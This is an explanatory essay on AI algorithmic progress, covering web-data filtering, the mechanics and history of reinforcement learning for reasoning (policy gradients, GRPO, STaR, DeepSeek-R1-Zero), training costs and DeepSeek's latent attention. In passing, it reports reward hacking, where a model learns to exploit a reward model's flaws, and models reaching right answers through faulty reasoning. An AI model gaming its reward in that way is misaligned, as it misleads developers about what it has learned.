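The small language model had 154 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and learned from Wikipedia, books and research papers. So tools available in 2019 could have delivered more than half of the best filter's improvement. They would have given a compute gain of about a factor of 1.4 or 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the best filter.

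The best filter depended on the right examples of good text. OpenAI already used a classifier to filter web text for GPT-3 in 2020, with Wikipedia, books and GPT-2's training text as the good examples. When Li and colleagues imitated that choice for a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the top tenth of pages, the model scored 37.5 on CORE, below the 38.3 they got with no classifier. The score rose to 41.0 when they instead used as good examples OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

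The Reddit posts existed in 2019, but OpenHermes could not have. Li and colleagues did not report how well the posts work alone, so it is unclear whether the full gain was available then. The later collections depend even more on recent models. Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 to label the examples for FineWeb-Edu, their selection of educational pages, and Wang and colleagues included both model-labelled and model-written text in their examples. Paying people to label pages might not have been a good substitute, since Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking text that trains good models.

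To find good filters, researchers had to train models on the filtered data, and they could have afforded to. At the 2020 prices used for the scaling-law experiment above, one of the 1.4-billion-parameter runs would have cost about $3,400. Runs with 412 million parameters would have cost about $300 each, and their ranking of ten collections agreed fairly well with the ranking from 7-billion-parameter runs (a correlation of 0.84). Testing fifty filters at the smaller size would have cost roughly $15,000.

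Public researchers therefore seem to have left a gain of perhaps two- to threefold unused for three or four years, mostly because they neglected extraction and simple filtering. The rest of the gain from data depended at least partly on better models that came later. Companies may have been quicker, since, as Penedo and colleagues note, they often treat their data selection as a trade secret.

### Small models and a finite web

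Patel and Han warn that their result may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal, while a large one may learn well from almost any useful data. They also think their comparison undervalues model research, much of which made larger training runs possible by preventing instability and memory shortages.

The evidence is mixed on whether datasets rank the same at larger scale. Li and colleagues found that the ranking stayed nearly the same as models grew from 2.8 billion to 7 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues report that models trained on FineWeb-Edu outscored those trained on unfiltered FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, after 8 billion tokens of training, and scored lower after 380 billion.

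Strict filtering also leaves too little text for large training runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass through Ultra-FineWeb's trillion English tokens uses about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly GPT-3's training compute. One pass through Li and colleagues' filtered collection of 3.8 trillion tokens would use about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. To use more compute, a developer has to repeat the text or accept worse pages, and Patel and Han say that dozens of repetitions work worse than a larger collection of lower average quality. Leading developers run out of filtered text at lower levels of compute, because they train on up to 100 times as many tokens as the 20-token rule recommends.

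The gain from filtering the web therefore probably shrinks as budgets grow, unlike the gain from the Transformer. Patel and Han mostly compared selections from the same archive, and they describe this kind of progress as using up a finite stock. Newly written data could add to that stock, but they did not test whether synthetic text does so without making models worse. If it doesn't, a shortage of data would also limit what automated researchers could gain by improving training data.

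## How reinforcement learning taught language models to reason

The limited supply of web text would matter less if a model could write useful training text itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes close to this. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and much of its lead over earlier models in mathematics and science came from this kind of training. The basic procedure is simple, which raises the question of why nobody had scaled it up sooner.

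### One round of training

The developer starts with a language model and a large collection of problems with known answers, such as mathematics exercises, or programming tasks that come with tests. In each round, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, which differ because the computer draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Each attempt contains written working and a final answer. A program compares the answer with the correct one, or runs the code against the tests, and returns a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The computer then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more probable, and the next round starts from the updated model.

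The developer supplies no worked solutions, and the checker ignores the working. This creates a difficulty, because the checker is a separate program that returns a bare 1 or 0, so the computer can't trace the error back through it to each weight. The policy gradient, a formula that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes attempt y at a given problem, and R(y) the reward for it. The success rate is

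J = Σ π(y) R(y)

summed over all possible attempts. The weights affect only π, and the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The last sum is an average over the attempts that the model would write, which means that a sample of G attempts is enough to estimate it:

∇J ≈ (1/G) Σ R_i ∇log π(y_i)

This update depends on the reward only through its value. The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which ordinary training also uses. With rewards of 1 and 0, the update is the same as ordinary training on the model's own correct attempts.

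The estimate is noisy, and subtracting a constant b from every reward makes it less so. As the probabilities of all attempts add up to 1, ∇log π averages to zero, and the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged. The natural choice for b is the reward one would expect. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method for language models after 2017, predicts it with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek introduced a cheaper way in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses the average reward of the group of attempts and divides by their standard deviation:

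A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

update = (1/G) Σ A_i ∇log π(y_i)

The advantage A_i is positive for attempts that did better than the group and negative for those that did worse, so the model also learns from its failures.

### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose the problem is: "Tom buys three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7 pencils. How many does he have left?" The model writes four attempts, and one is correct.

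| Attempt | Working | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 3 × 12 − 7 = 29 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 3 × (12 − 7) = 15 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 3 × 12 + 7 = 43 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Every token of an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The update therefore raises the probability of every token in attempt 2, including any clumsy or irrelevant ones, and lowers the probability of the tokens in each wrong attempt with a third of the weight.

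For rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, showed that the whole update simplifies. If k of the G attempts are correct, then

update = (√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average of ∇log π over correct attempts − average over wrong attempts)

The factor in front is the standard deviation again, here 0.433. In a toy model with a single weight θ that succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the difference in the second bracket is exactly 1. With a step size of 1, the update adds 0.433 to θ, and the success rate rises from 25% to 34%. Real training takes far smaller steps over many thousands of problems.

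If all four attempts had failed, or all four had succeeded, the factor would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. The probability that all G attempts in a group are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on that problem. For four attempts at a success rate of 25%, that is 32%. At a success rate of 1%, it is 92% for groups of eight and still 53% for groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to measured solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. The method thus needs a model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

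GRPO also keeps two safeguards from PPO. For each token it computes ρ, the token's probability under the changing model divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a token in the correct attempt is 1.2 times as probable as before, the objective gives no further reward for raising its probability on this batch. KL measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away.

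### From written-out steps to o1

The success of this procedure depends as much on the intermediate steps the model writes as on the update. A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a model that has to answer immediately can't use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering. With the scratchpad, a model with 8 billion parameters evaluated 50.7% of a set of polynomials correctly, compared with 31.8% when it answered directly.

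*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, October 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that became a standard test. The researchers, at OpenAI, had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems the verifier picked the best of 100 solutions, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. OpenAI was therefore checking a model's attempts automatically three years before o1, but it used the results to train the verifier and not the model that wrote the solutions.

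*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) described a method that needed no further training. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples before the question, and the model imitated their style. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K. It didn't help small models, whose working was fluent but illogical, and gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. The benefit disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots instead of the working, or wrote the working after the answer.

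Two months after that, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) published *STaR*, a method very close to the later one. They had a model with 6 billion parameters attempt training problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, trained the original model on them and repeated the cycle with the improved model. They pointed out that this approximates the policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0. For problems the model got wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and had it write a justification. The trained model scored 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge, against 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly, and almost matched a GPT-3 model 30 times its size.

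On GSM8K, though, the same procedure reached only 10.7%. The original model scored 3.1% with worked examples in the prompt, and 5.8% after training to answer directly. The model could learn only from problems it solved, which even with hints made up less than a third of the training set. Zelikman and colleagues used the model's most likely solution to each problem instead of a varied sample. More random sampling had made results worse, because more solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that the approach worked but wouldn't go far in mathematics.

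That worry about bad reasoning led researchers to reward individual steps. In November 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, the first systematic comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. They found that judging only final answers was an efficient way to get correct answers, but that correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or something that approximated it. In May 2023, OpenAI followed with *Let's Verify Step by Step* and released 800,000 labels for individual steps. Many people regard that work as the technical forerunner of o1, according to the commentary *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*.

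In *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), DeepSeek applied GRPO to a model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 questions and 64 attempts at each. The model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. These gains were modest compared with those that came a year later. The rewards still came from a trained reward model, so DeepSeek had not yet combined GRPO with automatic checking.

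OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and hid its training method and full chains of thought. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 with open weights and a detailed recipe. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who thinks almost all work that year on reinforcement learning for language models may have drawn on R1.

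### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, some of which used example solutions. R1-Zero is a cleaner experiment because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had never learned to follow instructions. DeepSeek used a short template to prompt the model for its reasoning first and then its answer. Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that combining GRPO with rule-based rewards removed two large networks from the usual set-up, the reward model and the one that predicts rewards.

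The reward had two parts. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a compiler and test cases checked answers to programming problems. The format reward required the model to enclose its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek avoided a trained reward model because the model under training could learn to exploit the reward model's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking.

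The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students with 30 problems over two papers. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. *DeepSeek-R1*, a summary of the paper by the blogger irregular6612, gives the score before reinforcement learning as 15.6%, or about 5 problems out of 30. After training, R1-Zero scored 77.9%, or about 23 problems, according to the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. A Nature Asia press release gives the same score, and 79.8% for R1. The January 2025 preprint reported 71.0% for R1-Zero and the same 79.8% for R1. In both versions of the paper, taking the most common answer from many attempts raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7%.

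The answers also grew longer during training, although no reward was based on length. The update can cause this if attempts with a second check are right more often, because their tokens then get positive advantages, including the phrases that lead into the check. The model began to write "Wait" in the middle of a solution and recheck its steps, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

It is unclear how much of this reinforcement learning created. DeepSeek-V3-Base had already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* cites a study by Sea AI Lab in Singapore that found the same kind of self-correction in several other base models before any reinforcement learning. It also cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model already specialized in mathematics, received random rewards. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage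 points, compared with 29 for real rewards. This result comes from one unusual model, and random rewards can't give a model an ability it lacks. But it suggests that part of the gain comes from getting a model to consistently use what it had already learned.

DeepSeek added the other training stages for R1 because R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. Those stages raised the AIME score by only two points, so the simple reward alone was enough to produce nearly all of the improvement in competition mathematics.

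### What the step was worth

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the step to reasoning models gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of one company's ordinary models to their scores on a test. They then used the curve to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the model the reasoning model was built on. For example, if the curve reaches 50% at 10^25 FLOP and 75% at 10^26, a reasoning model that scores 75% and was built on a 10^25 FLOP model has a gain of 10.

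For o1 and its presumed predecessor GPT-4o, Epoch's calculation gave about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch got broadly similar results on two mathematics tests and for the step from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

The estimate rests on few data points and on guesses about which model was built on which. Outsiders don't know, for instance, whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Newer models on the fitted curve also had better methods and data as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and the estimated gain comes out too low. The flat top of an S-curve pushes the estimate up, because a few extra points near the maximum score can correspond to an enormous amount of compute.

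A tenfold gain equals a little over two years of progress at the recent rate of decline in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Epoch AI suggests that this gain may exceed the Transformer's on these tests. That is plausible if the Transformer's gain was sevenfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate, but not if it was several hundredfold, as Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for large training runs. The comparison is also inexact because both estimates are based on loss on ordinary text, which reinforcement learning isn't meant to reduce.

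The gain varies with the task. About a tenth of the tests that Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Scores rose a great deal in mathematics but hardly at all in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematical answers are easy to check reliably and creative writing isn't, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a photograph's location is also easy to check.

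Part of the factor of 10 also comes from using more compute on each answer. For the Claude models, Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. On a multiplicative scale, that is a factor of about 3 each, so training alone would be worth about a year of progress. But reinforcement learning also made the longer thinking useful. In an earlier essay, Epoch AI noted that models like the original GPT-4 improved very little when users prompted them to think longer.

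Those tokens take a lot of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many. The alternative is an ordinary model with ten times the training compute. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, it would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and need 3.2 times as much compute per token, but it would still use only a sixth to a nineteenth of the reasoning model's compute per answer. For a base model with 100 billion parameters whose ordinary answers run to 500 tokens, the extra compute for reasoning would use up the training savings after roughly 2 to 6 billion answers.

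## Whether reinforcement learning for reasoning could have worked before 2024

The LessWrong post *Here’s something that confuses me about o1/o3* asks why nobody trained a model like o1 from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in 2022 or early 2023. The recipe is short, and its main ingredients were all public by January 2022. DeepMind had plenty of money and tried many unusual experiments at once, so the writer guessed that the obvious approach must fail without some unknown trick.

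R1-Zero has since shown that the approach works on a base model from late 2024. The length of the delay depends on whether it would also have worked on a base model from 2021 or 2022.

### Two early attempts

GPT-J, the open model used in STaR, solved only 3.1% of GSM8K before STaR training. GPT-2 could not begin to improve with the method even on addition, and Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the initial model has to be large enough to reason a little.

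Their arithmetic results show that training can still succeed from a very low start, though. GPT-J at first solved less than 1% of two-digit additions. It trained on problems of one to five digits and received the answer as a hint whenever it failed. After one round it solved 32% of two-digit additions, and after 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of all the additions, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to answer directly. GSM8K has no problems as easy as one-digit addition, and hints barely helped there. The team was also short of compute, so it capped the length of training and left a thorough search for better settings to others.

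Eight months after STaR, Uesato and colleagues ran nearly the same procedure on a much better base model, with 70 billion parameters, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. In each of five rounds, they sampled 96 attempts at each of 7,118 training problems. The model saw no human solutions except five worked examples in the prompt. The table compares error rates on GSM8K.

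| Model | Training on GSM8K | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | STaR | 89.3% |
| DeepMind's model, 70 billion | none | 41.5% |
| DeepMind's model, 70 billion | rewards for final answers | 23.5% |
| DeepMind's model, 70 billion | human-written solutions | 22.3% |
| Google's PaLM, 540 billion | none | 25.6% |
| Minerva (PaLM with extra mathematical text), 540 billion | none | 21.5% |

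The figures for DeepMind's model use the most common answer from 96 attempts, which inflates its advantage over GPT-J. With a single answer per problem, the rewards cut its error rate from 54.3% to 36.4%. Uesato and colleagues attributed the improvement over STaR to their better base model. That probably explains most of it, since their model started at 46% correct and GPT-J at 3%, but they also used 96 times as many attempts per problem.

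Rewards based only on final answers brought the 70-billion-parameter model level with PaLM on this test, though PaLM had taken about four times as much compute to train (2.5 × 10^24 FLOP against 5.9 × 10^23). The gain was therefore equivalent to about a fourfold increase in training compute, or somewhat less allowing for PaLM's poor balance of model size and training data.

Few readers in 2022 would have seen it that way, because training on human-written solutions to the same problems worked just as well. Rewards looked like a way to save on labelling. When the team applied them after training on human solutions, the share of wrong answers fell only from 22.3% to 20.2%. The model trained on final answers also reached 19.8% of its correct answers through faulty steps, against 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions, which worried researchers interested in safety. GSM8K was also poorly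 suited to discovering long reasoning, because its problems take only two to eight calculations, so a model gains little from checking its work or trying another route.

### How much depends on the base model

According to the essay *Teaching AI to reason*, reinforcement learning on step-by-step reasoning didn't seem to work before 2023 because individual steps were too unreliable. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a ten-step solution about 3% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, about 80% of its groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and it would learn nothing from them. At 95% per step, it completes the solution 60% of the time and learns nothing from fewer than 2% of the groups. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore turn almost no learning into steady learning.

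Base models were improving quickly in those years. According to figures collected by Uesato and colleagues, the error rate on GSM8K fell from 81.1% for GPT-3 to 41.8% for InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions, and 23.3% for Codex, which was trained on code. On the pre-algebra problems, the easiest in the MATH competition set, the best error rate fell from 92.3% in 2021, for GPT-3, to 29% in 2022, for Minerva.

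How much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on its existing reasoning habits as well as its starting score. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama, which soon stalled. Qwen already had four habits that Llama lacked: checking results, backing up after a mistake, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples that contained these habits, it matched or exceeded Qwen. Llama also matched Qwen after continued pretraining on mathematical web text filtered to favour the same habits.

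*OctoThinker*, another project that started from Llama 3.2, closed the same gap by changing the text used late in pretraining. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports larger gains for Qwen on mathematics but larger gains for Llama on clinical questions. In these experiments, the pretraining text mattered a great deal, and developers can choose it.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this more directly. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K, slightly less than GPT-J. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%, above STaR's 10.7%. Pretraining to that point took about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 600 times less than GPT-J's. So neither the size of GPT-J nor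 its starting score explains why STaR scored so low.

The comparison has weaknesses. The 18% excludes runs on the earliest copies that never improved. About a fifth of the text was high-quality mathematics, from a mix dating from November 2024. The gains from rewards were also smaller on the harder MATH problems. There, adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics increased the gain much more than making the model four times larger.

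### Gains from meaningless rewards

Researchers disagree about why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved so much when trained with random rewards. A reward unrelated to the model's attempt pushes the weights in no particular direction on average, so it should teach the model nothing.

One explanation is GRPO's clipping, which sets limits at 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token with an old probability of 0.9 can rise to at most 1.11 times that, so the upper limit never blocks an increase, while the lower limit blocks some decreases. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already favours, and Qwen2.5-Math favours a code-like style of working that suits these problems. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, also describes a study that found this effect too small to matter.

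The model may also have seen the test problems before. When researchers showed it the first 60% of each problem in the test set, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards cause the model to recall memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects contamination as the cause because the problems used for reinforcement learning appear in none of Qwen's listed sources, but the model could still have read the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the prompt format probably understated the model's starting score, in which case part of the gain only made up for a bad prompt.

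The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model. Llama and OLMo-2 improved little on the older test or got worse. But random rewards can help other models when the prompt elicits something useful. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that OLMo-2, trained with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, scored very differently depending on whether a maths instruction accompanied the strings. Qwen and Llama showed the same pattern.

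These results make much of the early research on cheap reasoning training a poor guide to what a 2021 model could have learned, because that research used Qwen models.

### Sharpening or new ability

Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that this kind of training adds no new reasoning. The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a base model solves every problem in a set 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@32 is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. If training makes it solve half the problems every time and the other half never, pass@1 rises to 50% but pass@32 falls to 50%, because the model has become more reliable on fewer problems.

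Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed in this way during training, and that the base model could already produce the solutions the trained model wrote. They therefore treat the base model as an upper bound on what this training can achieve. Six training algorithms did about equally well, and all fell far short of that bound. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could do. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) also concluded that GRPO amplifies existing abilities.

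Bansal and colleagues reproduced the narrowing only when they first trained the model on example solutions, which is the usual order in practice. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the upper bound. But a higher pass@32 can't prove that an ability is new. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing all 32 attempts, so the test can easily miss an ability the model already has.

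This disagreement matters less than it seems to for when reinforcement learning for reasoning could first have worked. On either view, the model learns from problems it already solves occasionally, and Bansal and colleagues found that the base model's pass@k predicts its performance after training. If Yue and colleagues are right, a reasoning model built on GPT-3 could at best have reliably solved the problems that GPT-3 solved occasionally, and those included very few competition problems.

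### What a 2021 model had not read

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many worked solutions written by chatbots have appeared on the web. DeepSeek acknowledged in the *Nature* version of its paper that some web pages collected to train its base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models. If reinforcement learning for reasoning works only on a model trained on such text, nobody could have made it work much earlier, and most of the apparent delay was not real.

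The best evidence against this is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The company pretrained the model without text written by language models and tried to filter out any that had slipped into its web data. Reinforcement learning then started from a base model that had never trained on reasoning traces, with a prompt like the one DeepSeek used. After thousands of steps, the finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 94.5% on the 2026 one.

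So chatbot-written text is probably not essential, although the filters may have missed some. But Microsoft's base model was far beyond anything available in 2021. Its main pretraining run used 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code, and took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20 times GPT-3's compute. The training data also included about 300 billion different tokens of high-quality mathematics, as many as GPT-3 was trained on across all subjects, and the model was trained on them about five times. Microsoft AI also used language models to extract, pair and grade the problems for reinforcement learning, which a developer in 2021 would have had to do largely by hand.

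Models with a much earlier cutoff exist, but nobody seems to have published this kind of reasoning training on one. The largest is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* says its developers are training a successor at the level of GPT-3 and may have enough old text for one at the level of GPT-3.5. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison notes that the existing chat version's later training used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, so it wouldn't be a clean test. The base model would be cleaner, but its training data included no computer code and very little of the mathematics available in 2021, so a failure of reinforcement learning on it would reveal little about GPT-3.

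### What a run would have cost

At 2N FLOP to generate a token and 6N to train on it, a reinforcement learning run that produces T tokens costs about

C = 8NT

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts R1's reinforcement learning at about 2 trillion tokens, 6 × 10^23 FLOP and $1 million. The formula gives the same compute, since DeepSeek's base model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Dividing by the 6ND FLOP of pretraining gives

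C / pretraining compute = 4T / 3D

This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the model. R1's reinforcement learning run used about 20% as much compute as pretraining because the base model was trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens. For GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion, the same number of generated tokens would have required nine times as much compute as pretraining.

A first experiment needs far less. A run with 50,000 problems, 16 attempts at each, 1,000 tokens per attempt and ten passes produces 8 billion tokens. If solutions in DeepMind's 2022 experiment averaged 150 tokens, the same formula gives perhaps 0.5 billion tokens and about 3 × 10^20 FLOP for that experiment. The dollar figures below assume the 2020 prices used earlier for the scaling-law experiment.

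| Base model | Pretraining (FLOP) | 8 billion tokens of reinforcement learning | Cost of that run | 2 trillion tokens, as for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^22 | $160,000 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| GPT-J (2021) | 1.4 × 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^20 | $5,500 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 4.5 × 10^21 | $64,000 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^22 | $490,000 | 8.6 × 10^24 |

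These estimates are too low for 2021, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it and the software for generating it was still poor. Zelikman and colleagues called text generation a bottleneck and noted that ten attempts took about ten times as long as one. Even so, several companies could have afforded the small run in any of these years. A run as long as R1's would have been prohibitively expensive in 2021, at roughly $40 million for GPT-3. In 2022 it would have used less than half of PaLM's training compute if the developer had started from a model like Chinchilla. By 2023 it would have taken about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI spent on GPT-4.

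Compute therefore limited how far a company could have developed the method before 2023, but it did not prevent anyone from discovering that the method worked.

### The earliest plausible date

If success means a large jump on competition mathematics, like R1-Zero's, the earliest plausible date is around the middle of 2022. Google then had Minerva, which had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and already solved most pre-algebra problems in MATH. The small run in the table would have used about 1.4% as much compute as PaLM's pretraining. DeepMind's result later that year shows that rewarding final answers worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, even with a crude method and very little data. A date in 2021 seems too early for anything beyond school mathematics, because GPT-3 rarely solved competition problems.

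Early 2024 is the latest plausible date for when reinforcement learning for reasoning could first have worked. The clear successes that used little or no example reasoning, R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1, both started from base models pretrained with more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP on data that included a lot of mathematics and code. GPT-4 had finished pretraining by August 2022, but most other companies had no comparable model until late 2023 or 2024. DeepSeek's first attempt with GRPO, in February 2024, gained only five points on MATH, though it didn't use automatic checking of answers.

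Reinforcement learning for reasoning seems most likely to have become feasible in 2023, about a year to a year and a half before o1's release. The delay in discovery was probably shorter, because press reports of an advance in mathematical reasoning at OpenAI go back to November 2023. Some of the remaining time was ordinary development. A reply to the LessWrong question pointed out that when a new training method does worse than the old one, researchers can't easily tell whether the idea is bad or the code has a bug.

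Running the modern recipe on an old base model could narrow this range. The largest of Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, would be a good choice. It has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about the same as Chinchilla, and nearly all of that text predates ChatGPT. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip running at a quarter of its peak speed, 8 billion tokens of reinforcement learning would cost around $12,000, and a run as long as R1's about $3 million. The training problems should come from sources published before 2022, and the tests from recent competitions, which the model can't have been trained on. Running the same code on a modern base model of similar size would show whether a failure comes from the old model or from the set-up.

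A large gain on the old Llama model would mean that reinforcement learning for reasoning could have worked in 2022. If the gain appeared only after further pretraining on mathematics and code from before 2022, the old model lacked the right training text. Google had already chosen such text for Minerva, so the method could still have worked in 2022 for any company that did the same. If both versions failed and the modern model succeeded, the method needed better base models, and the delay in discovering it was probably a few months.

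## DeepSeek's cheap models: a sudden drop in cost or the existing trend

R1 made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Most of the alarm was about cost. A month earlier DeepSeek had released V3, the model underlying R1, and put the cost of its final training run at $5.6 million. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put training costs at "much more" than $100 million in 2023. A twentyfold cut from a few overlooked methods would be strong evidence of an overhang, but costs fall every year anyway, so the comparison needs more care than it got at the time.

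### A smaller memory for attention

When a Transformer writes an answer, each new token draws on the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The computer stores these lists instead of recalculating them, and for long texts they fill the chip's memory. With the settings in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each layer has 128 attention units (heads) working in parallel, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers. Standard attention would therefore store

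2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768

numbers per token per layer. Latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced in V2 earlier in 2024, stores a compressed version. It multiplies the token's internal list h by a matrix that shrinks it to 512 numbers, and rebuilds the keys and values from those when it needs them:

c = W_down h
keys = W_key c, values = W_value c

Training adjusts all three matrices, so the model learns what to keep. Another key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, encodes the token's position. The total is 512 + 64 = 576 numbers, a 57-fold reduction.

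At two bytes per number, V3's 61 layers would need about 4 megabytes for each token of a conversation with standard attention, but need only about 70 kilobytes with latent attention. An H800, the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek used, has 80 gigabytes of memory. If it held nothing else, that would be enough for 20,000 tokens with standard attention or 1.1 million with latent attention. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the saving as up to 93.3%, compared with 98.2% here, presumably because it uses a different baseline.

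This makes the finished model cheaper to run but does little to reduce the cost of training. The Huawei paper also reports that each H800 in DeepSeek's service generates an average of 1,850 tokens per second. At $2 an hour for the chip, a million tokens cost about $0.30.

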